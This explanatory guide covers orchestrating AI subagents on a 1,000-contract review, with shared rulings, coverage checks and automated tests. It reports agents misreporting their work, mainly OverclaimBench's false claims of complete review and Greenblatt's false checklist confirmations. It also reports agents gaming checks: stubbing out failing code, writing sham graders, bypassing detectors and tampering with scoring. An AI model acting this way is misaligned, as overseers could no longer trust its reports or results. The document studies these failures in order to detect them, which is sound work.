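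Lan and colleagues require the output format to include a source next to every important conclusion so that the main agent can verify it. In the contracts job, the quotation and page number might lengthen a report from 600 tokens to 1,200. Fifty such reports total 60,000 tokens, which still fits in the 128,000-token context window of Lan and colleagues' main agent.

Acceptance criteria should be things the subagent can check before it reports. For example, it can count its rows and confirm that each answer has a quotation. An instruction like "Make sure everything is accurate" gives it nothing specific to check.

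Subagents need permission to stop because one that has to fill every cell will enter something even when the contract has no answer. But subagents can also give up too early, as did the agent that said the expert report was missing. The brief in the table therefore requires the subagent to state what it looked for and where, so that the orchestrator can tell whether a clause is missing or the file was never opened. In Heng's design, "unresolved" is a request for more information and never counts as a pass.

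Since the 50 pieces of the contracts job are alike, the orchestrator can write one brief and change only the list of files. It should copy the shared text exactly, because it could drop or alter a condition if it rewrote the brief each time. Briefs are harder to write for jobs that need different kinds of subagent. In tests by Gao and colleagues, models had more trouble delegating when a task depended on assigning suitable roles, as in tracing a software failure through several kinds of system record.

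Gao and colleagues also improved orchestrators by adding lessons from earlier runs to their context. These lessons included working methods and notes on which models suited which subtasks. A company that repeats the contracts job every spring could similarly start with last year's brief and the questions subagents raised about it.

### Longer briefs, a shared record or one decision-maker

The simplest response to inconsistency is to add more conventions. Forty extra rules of 30 tokens each would add 1,200 tokens to the brief, or 60,000 across 50 subagents, which is 2% of the 3 million in the contracts. This is a small addition, but the extra rules cover only the questions the orchestrator thought of before the job began, a problem that human contracts share.

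A shared decision record, which is a file of numbered rulings that every subagent reads and only the orchestrator changes, can cover questions that come up later. Suppose a subagent marks a renewal date "unresolved" because the contract renews every month. The orchestrator decides how to record such contracts and adds the ruling to the file, so later subagents follow it. But subagents that have already finished may have chosen their own solution, and if all 50 run at once, the ruling comes too late for most of them.

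A trial run reduces this problem. The orchestrator could start with six batches, collect the questions they raise and settle them before starting the other 44. If ten of the 1,000 contracts renew monthly and the orchestrator draws the trial batches at random, there is a 72% chance that the 120 trial contracts include at least one. If only one contract renews monthly, the chance is 12%. The trial will miss many rare cases, but those affect few rows. Random selection matters because batches in alphabetical order would group each supplier's contracts together.

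Subagents may not notice when a ruling changes while they are working. In a simulated telecoms help desk, Heng changed a figure after the agent had read it. In all 20 runs without a check for such changes, the agent acted on the old figure without rereading it. Each report should therefore include the number of the latest ruling the subagent had read, so the orchestrator knows which batches to revisit.

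A new rule may also require information that nobody has collected. Heng simulated 200 purchasing projects, without language models, in which the approval rules changed partway through. Software that kept the old rules approved 3,961 invalid purchases. When Heng updated the rules but not the information the software could use, the software blocked 2,618 valid purchases. Reselecting the necessary information after each rule change avoided both errors, at 28% of the cost of sharing everything. In the contracts job, a ruling that notice runs from the day the supplier receives it would be useless if subagents had not recorded how each contract defines receipt.

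Some decisions are so closely linked that one agent should make all of them. Deciding which documents belong to the same supplier relationship is an example, as the Hansen companies show. A first round of subagents could return each file's supplier name, document type and references to other documents. At 40 tokens per file, these results would total 40,000 tokens, which one agent can read at once. That agent would group the linked documents, and a second round of subagents would read each group together. Lan and colleagues take a similar approach to web research, where subagents gather evidence and only the main agent decides between conflicting reports.

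This adds a stage that must finish before the second round can start, and a wrong grouping affects every subagent that relies on it. The deciding agent also needs enough information. Heng points out that a lead agent with only summaries has a partial view, like the other agents. If the names and references don't settle whether "Hansen Marine" and "Hansen Shipping" are the same supplier, the deciding agent should open the contracts.

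A sensible plan for the 1,000 contracts is to have one agent group the linked documents, give every subagent the same short brief, and add rulings to a shared record after a trial run. No study cited here compares this plan with the alternatives. Heng has proposed, but not yet run, an experiment to compare a team designed around shared decisions with a conventional team and with agents working in sequence.

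## Checking that the reported work was done

The brief for the contracts job requires a row for every listed file. A subagent can meet that requirement by entering a plausible date and "90 days" in every row, without opening any of the contracts. The orchestrator receives only the report, and the subagent can write "all 20 contracts reviewed" just as easily when it isn't true.

The tool records in the transcript are stronger evidence than the subagent's account of its work, because the software around the model writes them each time it carries out a request. If a subagent never asked for a file, no text from that file appears in its transcript. An agent overclaims when it reports work that its transcript shows it did not do. A reviewer can check this without judging whether the agent meant to mislead, and it is still an overclaim if the delivered work is correct.

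### How often reports hide unread files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared reports with transcripts for twelve models. Their test, OverclaimBench, consists of five jobs:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files);
- a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files);
- a decision on whether to release payments software (221 files);
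- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files);
- a planning brief drawn from a software team's backlog (519 files).

In each job, the agent had to write a one-page brief and state the scope of its review. The jobs were long but feasible. The tools worked, all the files were available, and each set of files fitted in the context window of every proprietary model. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own coding tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three jobs involving code. This left 1,140 runs.

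To measure coverage, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appear in no other file. They counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in a tool result that the model could see. The line could come from opening the file, a keyword search or a command that printed many files at once, and lines read by subagents also counted. A file name in a folder listing did not count. This measure is lenient, since an agent gets credit for a whole file after seeing one line of it.

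Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. For each of these 774 runs, a language model compared the agent's final report with the list of untouched files. It sorted the reports by whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it or explicitly claimed a complete review. The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each job, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off, and checked whether each report mentioned them.

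| Result of the run | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, gap omitted | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, complete review claimed | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it omits or denies the gap. They found that 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading, with rates ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The judging model assessed each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, so random variation in its verdicts doesn't explain the result.

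In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported having read all 240 in full. Other reports misled without a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments software, but it had seen text from only 136 of them. Of Grok-4.6's incomplete runs, 9.8% contained an explicit false claim, and 65.9% just didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 never misled by omission alone, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs. Software that only tested explicit statements would catch Opus 5's misleading reports and miss most of Grok's.

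These counts also show that claims of completeness were true at most 47% of the time. Even if all 366 complete runs were reported as complete, the 409 false claims would outnumber the true ones.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file, and most of the difference is probably because they read less. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when every line needed to identify it had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Runs that admitted a gap had a high miss rate partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. Reports that admit a gap at least show that work remains. In one, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap, which is enough information to assign those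 proofs again.

The test has only five jobs, and the researchers made them deliberately demanding. They used large, nested folders and spread the evidence for a defect over several files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They warn against applying the rates to all agent work.

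The contracts job differs in ways that could matter. Each subagent has 20 files rather than hundreds, and it must return something for each one. An agent can write a one-page brief after reading only part of a folder, but a subagent that skips a contract has to leave out a row, mark it "unresolved" or invent the values. The 67.9% figure therefore doesn't predict how the contracts job will go. The job still needs checking for the same reason, which is that a report seldom reveals a gap.

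### What changes when subagents do the reading

When models were not told whether to delegate, they differed widely in how often they did. Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Opus 5 in none. To isolate the effect of delegation, Smyth and colleagues ran a separate experiment with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models. Each model did each of the five jobs 20 times when told to use subagents and 20 times when told not to, for a total of 1,200 runs.

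| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews that touched every file | 258 of 600 | 405 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 276 of 342 (80.7%) | 183 of 195 (93.8%) |

Delegation made the reviews more thorough on every measure. It also reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. But the number of incomplete reviews that admitted being incomplete also fell, from 66 to 12. By the same calculation as before, at most 55% of claims of completeness were true without subagents, and at most 81% were true with them.

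The average also hides gaps. With subagents, the average run touched 97.3% of the files, but about a third of runs missed at least one. In the contracts job, if one subagent skips eight contracts, coverage of the whole folder is still 99.2%. The orchestrator therefore needs a list of unopened files as well as a percentage.

We can't tell from this experiment where the false claims began, because the researchers combined the reading by orchestrators and subagents and gave their judging model only the final report. An orchestrator might have invented a claim of full coverage or repeated a subagent's.

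There is some evidence that orchestrators repeat subagents' claims without checking them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, includes a review by another model, Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 compared a near-final draft of the section on Opus 5's behaviour with Anthropic's internal discussions and found that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves as an orchestrator. According to the review, internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic calls the review broadly reasonable and plans to analyse work with subagents in future. The passage does not give a rate for unverified relaying.

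The more subagents there are, the more likely the orchestrator is to relay a false report. Suppose each of the 50 subagents in the contracts job reports its coverage correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 reports are correct is then 36%. If the orchestrator combines them into "all 1,000 contracts reviewed", the purchasing manager sees one unqualified statement and can't tell which of the reports might be false.

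Some orchestrators do check their subagents' work. In one release review, Claude Fable 5 divided the 221 files among six subagents and reported that it had then compared every serious finding with the source. The transcripts show that the subagents read every line, and the review found all four planted defects. But rechecking findings would not have revealed a skipped file, because the orchestrator would have had no findings from that file to recheck.

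### Why agents present unfinished work as finished

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed the name "apparent-success-seeking" for this tendency to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other goals, across many kinds of task. He thinks the models have a patchwork of habits that earned good scores in training. He doesn't think they have a coherent hidden aim or are sabotaging the work on purpose.

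His evidence is mostly his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that its operations could run asynchronously and stop partway. The model wrote new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model described its work as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

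Greenblatt suspects poor incentives in reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour a grader scores highly. If the grader can't easily check a task, a model that skips the difficult part without saying so may score better than one that attempts it and visibly fails. Training may also reward finishing early, for example by penalising long answers or by failing attempts that overrun the context window.

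Smyth and colleagues describe two ways in which such training could lead to overclaiming. One is specification gaming, where a model learns to produce whatever satisfies the grader because the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing summary. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where the training tasks are so easy that the model always does what it reports, so nothing teaches it to prefer doing the work over claiming it. The difference then appears only on longer jobs, where doing the work takes much more effort but claiming to have done it still takes little. Their experiments don't test either explanation.

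According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. The training was therefore not enough to prevent misleading reports on these jobs, though we can't tell how much it helped without a version of the models that lacked it.

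Greenblatt's account calls for caution, partly for reasons he gives himself. He often uses models near the limit of their abilities, on long tasks that are hard to check, so ordinary users probably see the problem less. It is also hard to distinguish a tendency to oversell from a lack of ability, since an agent could overclaim simply because it has lost track of which files it opened. Some people told him that the problem was less severe in OpenAI's Codex. He expected rapid progress, with a roughly 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year and a 45% chance that it would be almost eliminated.

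More recent evidence is consistent with partial progress. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was substantially better at disclosing bad or lazy behaviour and scored best of the company's models in an automated audit of behaviour. Its misleading rate on OverclaimBench was the lowest of the twelve models, but still 59%. Some external users who tried the model before release complained that it did not do everything they had asked.

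The behaviour also occurs in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes where an agent departed from what the developer wanted. This is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions, so it doesn't give the chance that any one report is false.

The cause of a false report matters less to someone running a job than to someone training a model. Comparing the report with the tool records reveals the eight unread contracts whether the subagent was overselling its work or had lost count.

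### Finding the gaps and sending them back

Suppose subagent 27 opens only 12 of its 20 contracts, which is 60% coverage. It fills in the other eight rows by copying the most common pattern in the contracts it read, then returns all 20 rows and writes "all 20 contracts reviewed".

The first check needs no language model. Software searches subagent 27's tool results for text from each of its 20 assigned files. It searches for text rather than file names because a folder listing would contain all 20 names. Contracts written from the same template share most of their wording, so the software should either search for lines that occur in only one contract, as Smyth and colleagues did, or match each result to the file that the subagent requested. It returns the names of eight files from which the subagent received no text.

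The next check is on the evidence for each answer. The brief requires a quotation and page number for both the renewal date and the notice period, so the software can search for each quotation in two places.

| Is the quotation in the contract? | Is it in the tool results for that contract? | What probably happened | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The subagent received the clause | Keep the row for further checks |
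| Yes | No | It guessed standard wording correctly | Send the contract back |
| No | No | It invented or altered the wording | Send the contract back |

Both searches are necessary. If five of the eight contracts that subagent 27 did not read contain the standard phrase "ninety (90) days' written notice", its copied quotations for those five will match, and a search of the contracts alone would pass them. The notice periods may be right, but the subagent has not looked for an appendix that changes them, and it has no basis for the renewal dates.

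A quotation can support a date in a contract, but other claims need a longer chain of evidence. A claim that sales fell by 4% might depend on a data file, a script that removed duplicates, a calculation and a test of the result. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's session into a graph. The system keeps the original records, groups them into pieces of evidence and stages of work, and links each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. An auditor could trace the sales figure back to the data file and easily spot a claim without links. The paper's examples, from data analysis and coding, show what an auditor can see in such a graph, but not how often it would expose a false claim.

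The software can now compare the report with the records. Subagent 27 overclaimed by saying it had reviewed 20 contracts when it had received text from only 12. The comparison should cover every report, not just those that claim completeness, because the same eight contracts would be unread if the subagent had returned 20 rows without comment. The orchestrator should also take the figures in its covering summary from the tool records, so that the purchasing manager sees "992 contracts opened, 8 sent back" instead of 50 repeated assurances.

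The orchestrator then gives the eight contracts, about 24,000 tokens in total, to a new subagent with the same brief. It could instead resume subagent 27, but the 12 contracts that subagent has already read take up 36,000 tokens, and adding the other eight would nearly fill a 64,000-token window. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 was most likely to stop early near the end of its context window. The orchestrator should leave the old values out of the new brief, since a polished but wrong report can mislead an AI reviewer. The software then runs the same checks on the new report.

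Greenblatt tried several ways to make agents finish their work, including a checklist to complete before stopping and software that let them stop only after they wrote a sentence confirming that they had completed the checklist. Sometimes they wrote the sentence when it was false. Acceptance should therefore depend on the tool records rather than on a subagent's statement. Agents also cited time limits that did not exist, used budgets as a reason to stop and labelled missing work as a "documented limitation". In the contracts job, a note that eight contracts are unread should lead to rework, not acceptance.

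Opus 4.6 spent so long on a very thorough checklist that its overall performance seemed to get worse. A planning agent that divided the work into smaller tasks, reviewed the results and created a new task for anything missing helped more. Asking "did you complete the full instructions?" also worked surprisingly well, because the agents typically admitted at once that they had not. An orchestrator can easily add that question, but it should still verify a "yes".

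Coverage checks are worth running on all 50 subagents. If three subagents each skipped eight contracts, the table would have 24 rows for contracts that no subagent read, more than the 20 wrong rows the company expects from ordinary mistakes. Text matching takes little work compared with rereading the contracts, and running it as each report arrives catches the gaps before the orchestrator merges the table.

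### A file can be open and still misread

The software will sometimes flag work that is sound. For example, a subagent might write a short program that returns only the dates from all 20 contracts. Its transcript would contain almost no contract text, so its coverage would appear close to zero. The brief can prevent most of these false alarms by requiring any such program to also return the clause around each date.

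The check will also pass unsound work, even if nobody has falsified the transcript. Among the OverclaimBench runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. For the contracts job, the software should therefore check that the subagent received the pages with the renewal and notice clauses, and any appendix they refer to. Text can also disappear from the context window when the software compacts the conversation, though the transcript still shows a complete reading.

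An agent can receive the right text and still not use it. Smyth and colleagues found that agents failed to report a planted defect 16.8% of the time even when they had received every line needed to identify it. In one follow-up, they gave a model a single file with a faulty proof. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking what was on the page. Similarly, a subagent that has read eleven contracts with 90 days' notice could enter 90 for a twelfth that specifies 60. The search will catch the error if the subagent also changes the quotation to 90, but not if it quotes "60 days" accurately and enters 90 in the row.

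Subagent 12 confused the signing date with the Effective Date, but none of the checks described here catch the error, because the subagent opened the contract, quoted a genuine clause and truthfully reported that it had reviewed all 20 files.

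## Testing the output automatically

Software can also test the answers themselves. If the table lists a contract as signed on 12 March 2024 and renewed on 1 January 2023, the row is clearly wrong, even without opening the file. Such a check is deterministic, so the same row always gets the same verdict. It needs no judgement from a person or a model, and it takes seconds to run on all 1,000 rows.

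The simplest rules cover format and range. Every renewal date must be a real calendar date, every notice period must be a whole number of days, and each of the 1,000 file names must appear exactly once. Other rules compare fields, so the orchestrator should have the subagents record the signing date, the Effective Date and the term length as well as the two answers. Software can then check whether the Effective Date plus the term matches the renewal date. It can also read the number in the quoted notice clause and convert it to calendar days.

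| Error in the row | Rule | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal date of 31 June 2027 | The date must exist | Yes |
| Renewal date before the signing date | The contract must renew after signing | Yes |
| Clause says "60 days", row says 90 | The row must match the quotation | Yes |
| Clause says "six weeks", row says 30 | A week counts as seven days | Yes |
| Signing date used as the Effective Date | All of the above | No |
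| An appendix changes the notice period, and the row follows the main clause | All of the above | No |

Suppose subagent 12 reads a contract signed on 12 March 2024, with an Effective Date of 1 January 2024 and a three-year term. The contract renews on 1 January 2027, but subagent 12 enters the signing date in both date columns and calculates a renewal date of 12 March 2027. The row passes every rule because that date exists, comes after the signing date and equals the recorded Effective Date plus three years. With 90 days' notice, the purchasing manager has to cancel by 3 October 2026, but the deadline based on the table is 12 December. A rule that flagged every row with identical signing and effective dates would catch this error, but it would also flag every contract that took effect on the day it was signed.

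A rule can also catch fewer errors than expected. Swapping the day and the month changes 353 of the dates in a year, and 221 of those swaps produce an impossible date because the day is above 12. A calendar check would therefore catch 63% of swaps if every date were equally likely to be swapped. But a subagent is most likely to swap them when the contract gives a date like 03/04/2027, which could mean 3 April or 4 March. Both dates exist, so the check misses the error whichever one is correct.

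Some rules always hold, while others have exceptions. A contract cannot renew before it takes effect, so the software can reject any row whose renewal date is earlier than its effective date. A notice period of more than 180 days is unusual but possible, so the software should flag the row for a second look. In both cases the orchestrator should send the contract back for a fresh reading. If it sends only the error message, the subagent can satisfy the renewal rule by entering any date after the effective date.

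If 20 of 1,000 rows are wrong and 8 of those break a rule, the detection rate is 40%. The other 12 wrong rows are among the 992 that pass, so the error rate falls from 2% to 1.2%.

### Programs are easier to test than tables

Software can run a program and check its behavior, which allows stricter tests. The compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, first checks types and rejects code that declares a value to be a number and then uses it as text. A test suite runs the program on prepared inputs and compares the results with the required ones. If nobody has written down the required results, software can run a trusted program on the same inputs and compare the two programs' outputs.

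Two large projects in 2026 used these methods to control the work of many agents. The two people who ran the projects wrote the main accounts, and both work at Anthropic, which made the models they used.

### Bun, tested against its own test suite

Bun is a widely used toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. He chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. The port took 11 days and about 50 workflows in Claude Code, each a scripted loop that gave agents one item after another from a list.

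Bun's existing test suite was the standard of correctness. Its tests are in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so they worked on the new version unchanged. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. The old code was a second standard, because the agents translated it closely enough for a reader to compare the two versions side by side.

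Sumner divided the work differently at each stage. Agents first translated 1,448 files, file by file. Next they worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, grouped by part of the program, and then the failing test files. Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each piece, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth applied the corrections.

There were several false starts. Agents shared copies of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded the others' unsaved work, so Sumner banned those commands. When he later asked for every part of the program to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which the compiler accepts. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

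Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port into the main code once the whole suite passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. The port still had 19 known regressions, faults that the old version did not have. The team has since fixed them all, but the count includes only faults that someone has noticed.

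Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. In one case, a line of code both checked a condition and did necessary work. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust removes it from the version that users receive, so the feature worked in debugging versions and broke after release. In another, an agent left a placeholder of 64 in place of a larger number, which cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Evidently no test reached that limit, but real projects did.

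Sumner did much of the checking himself. Before the main run, he spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read the resulting documents and tried the process on three files. During the run, he read the agents' output and, when something went wrong, changed the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were actually running, tried commands on his own machine and compared much of the old and new code.

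Even then, he was not confident enough to release the result. The team went through 11 rounds of AI security review and began continuous fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes after 100 billion runs of the parts of Bun that read files.

Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in a released copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code's everyday use now runs on the new Bun. Wide use makes a serious undiscovered fault less likely, but it doesn't show how many smaller faults remain.

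### A compiler tested against GCC

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. To test the compiler, the agents had public test suites, a set of real programs that it had to build, and GCC, a long-established compiler whose results Carlini could trust.

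The agents chose their own problems, with no orchestrator to assign them. An agent claimed a problem by adding a small file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same one, the version-control software made the second choose again. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which counted as a single enormous test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

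Carlini used GCC to divide that test into smaller ones. His software compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that the new compiler had handled. If it failed, the software could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again, narrowing down the faulty ones. This let agents work on different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so finding those faults required a further search.

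The contracts job could use a trusted source in a similar way. If the company's lawyers already keep a register of renewal dates for 150 of the contracts, software can compare it with the table and list the differences. The register may be out of date, so a difference could be an error in either the register or the table.

Agents could spend hours running tests, so Carlini gave them an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests for quicker feedback. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could see exactly what it had broken, and different agents got different samples. If 16 samples of 10% are independent, there is about a 19% chance that none of them includes a given test, so samples can't replace a full run.

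Towards the end, new features frequently broke existing ones. Carlini added automatic tests for every change and stricter enforcement, but by his account the problem persisted. The finished compiler passes 99% of most test suites and can build Linux for three kinds of processor, but it can't build every program, and the parts that do the last steps of the translation still have bugs. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it compiles also run less efficiently than those GCC produces without optimisation, which tests that only check for correct output can't detect.

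Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. He argues that the tests must be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, later reviewed the code. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Lattner was generally impressed and said that design and stewardship matter more once AI does the implementation.

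### Code that passes its tests may still be unusable

Tests cover a limited set of behaviour, and people often want more than that from the work. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied the size of this gap by giving 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent never saw the tests those developers had written, so it couldn't tailor its code to them.

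The agent's code passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts in detail, four of which had passed, and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt usable, about a third of the time the original task took.

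Four passing attempts are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and a commenter on METR's summary warns readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously. The two projects also have unusually high standards. In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* names the projects as scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest.

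Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-generated changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests* explains that this figure allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency, which the researchers estimated by having them review human-written changes too. The reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to do the main job, according to daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*.

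The study tested models from mid-2024 to late 2025, and unlike human developers, they had no chance to revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't present the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The missing revision step is a reason to send delegated work back with comments before giving up on it.

FrontierCode, a benchmark published in June 2026 by Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, provides evidence on newer models. More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects turned their reasons for accepting or refusing changes into grading criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", such as incorrect results, poor performance or changes outside the scope of the task, while others, such as style and readability, would not necessarily stop a merge (The Context, *FrontierCode*, 2026). Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on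 the hardest subset, with 13.4%.

That score comes from difficult tasks, so it doesn't mean that maintainers have become harder to satisfy since METR's study. Separating blockers from lesser criteria is useful for other kinds of work too. In the contracts job, a missing quotation should block a row, because someone would have to reopen the contract to verify the answer. An inconsistent abbreviation in a supplier's name doesn't have to block it.

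### Tests that fail correct work

A test can also reject a good answer. One of Bun's old tests fed it a file with 25,000 nested levels and required it to stop with an error. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the whole file, so it failed the test.

OpenAI found many flawed tests when it audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI no longer relies on the benchmark because models had seen the problems before (contamination) and because the tests had faults. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder) reports that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500, without counting any faults in the other 362.

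A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, explains how such tests arise. Developers write them to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues. The tests may require details of that change that the task description never mentions, such as the exact wording of an error message, so an agent that solves the problem in another way fails.

The same thing would happen in the contracts job if the software required "90" and a subagent returned "90 days". An orchestrator that blames the subagent for every failure would assign the same work again, and the new subagent would probably fail the same way. If many subagents fail the same rule, the orchestrator should examine the rule and the brief before it reruns anything.

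### When the worker also writes the test

An agent that has to produce both the work and its test has an easy way to finish. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents this in detail. The K2 Team, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, had agents turn real software changes into training tasks for other models. Each task needed a grader, a script that would fail before the correct change and pass after it.

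A grader can meet that requirement without testing anything, for instance by checking whether certain files exist. In early runs, the agents often took such shortcuts. The team added software that searched for graders using known tricks, such as ones that looked for text from the reference solution or ignored the result of the test command. The agents got around it with custom commands. The team then had a language model read each grader and a record of its run, to confirm that real tests produced the result and that the result changed when the solution was in place.

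An honest agent can also write a bad test. In the team's science tasks, an agent sometimes used the same wrong formula in the reference solution and the grader, so the grader accepted the reference solution and rejected every correct answer. Such shared mistakes were the main reason tasks wrongly appeared unsolvable. If subagent 12 wrote a test for its own rows, the test would also add the term to the signing date, and the wrong renewal dates would pass.

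To fix this, the team kept the solution's code separate from the grader's. As a third check, they substituted the expected answer into the original problem to see whether it fitted. They also tested every grader with empty, wrong, malformed, truncated and partly correct answers, all of which had to score zero.

Other shortcuts were possible because agents at first had full control of the machine on which the grader later ran. An agent could write its own score in advance, replace the software that the grader used, or leave a program running to change the score afterwards. The team took away that control and had the grader clear the score folder, stop leftover programs, and fail the attempt if any of these steps went wrong. Later audits found no more cases of this kind. Some graders also used so few test cases that an agent could pass with a list of 25 memorised answers, and the team added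 a check for that.

The finished model still found shortcuts on a public benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Another AI model flagged 24 of its 500 passing attempts (4.8%) as using a shortcut instead of solving the task. Two of the 24 had tampered with a program or script used in the tests. The other 22 had used answers found in files on the machine or on the internet. In one of these, the agent accidentally lost the data it was meant to recover, then found the benchmark's own solution online. The count depends on the flagging model's judgement, so it is not a measured rate of cheating.

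### Who sets the test, and who sees it

The principal or the orchestrator should set the acceptance tests before the work starts. A worker that sets them afterwards can fit them to whatever it has produced, and it will repeat its own misunderstandings in them. A test that turns out to be wrong can still be changed, and Carlini added many tests along the way. But the worker shouldn't make the change, and the orchestrator should run the new version on everything it has already accepted.

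The test and the expected answers should also be out of the worker's reach. In the contracts job, the software that checks the rows should run where no subagent can edit it, and the lawyers' register should not be in the contracts folder. An instruction not to look is a weak safeguard. The K2 Team found that agents also bypassed written prohibitions that the grader didn't check.

Some tests should stay visible to the subagents, because agents use test results to correct their own work. Both the Bun port and the C compiler depended on this. The subagents can see the rules on formats, units and quotations, since following them is part of the job, but they should not see which contracts have known answers.

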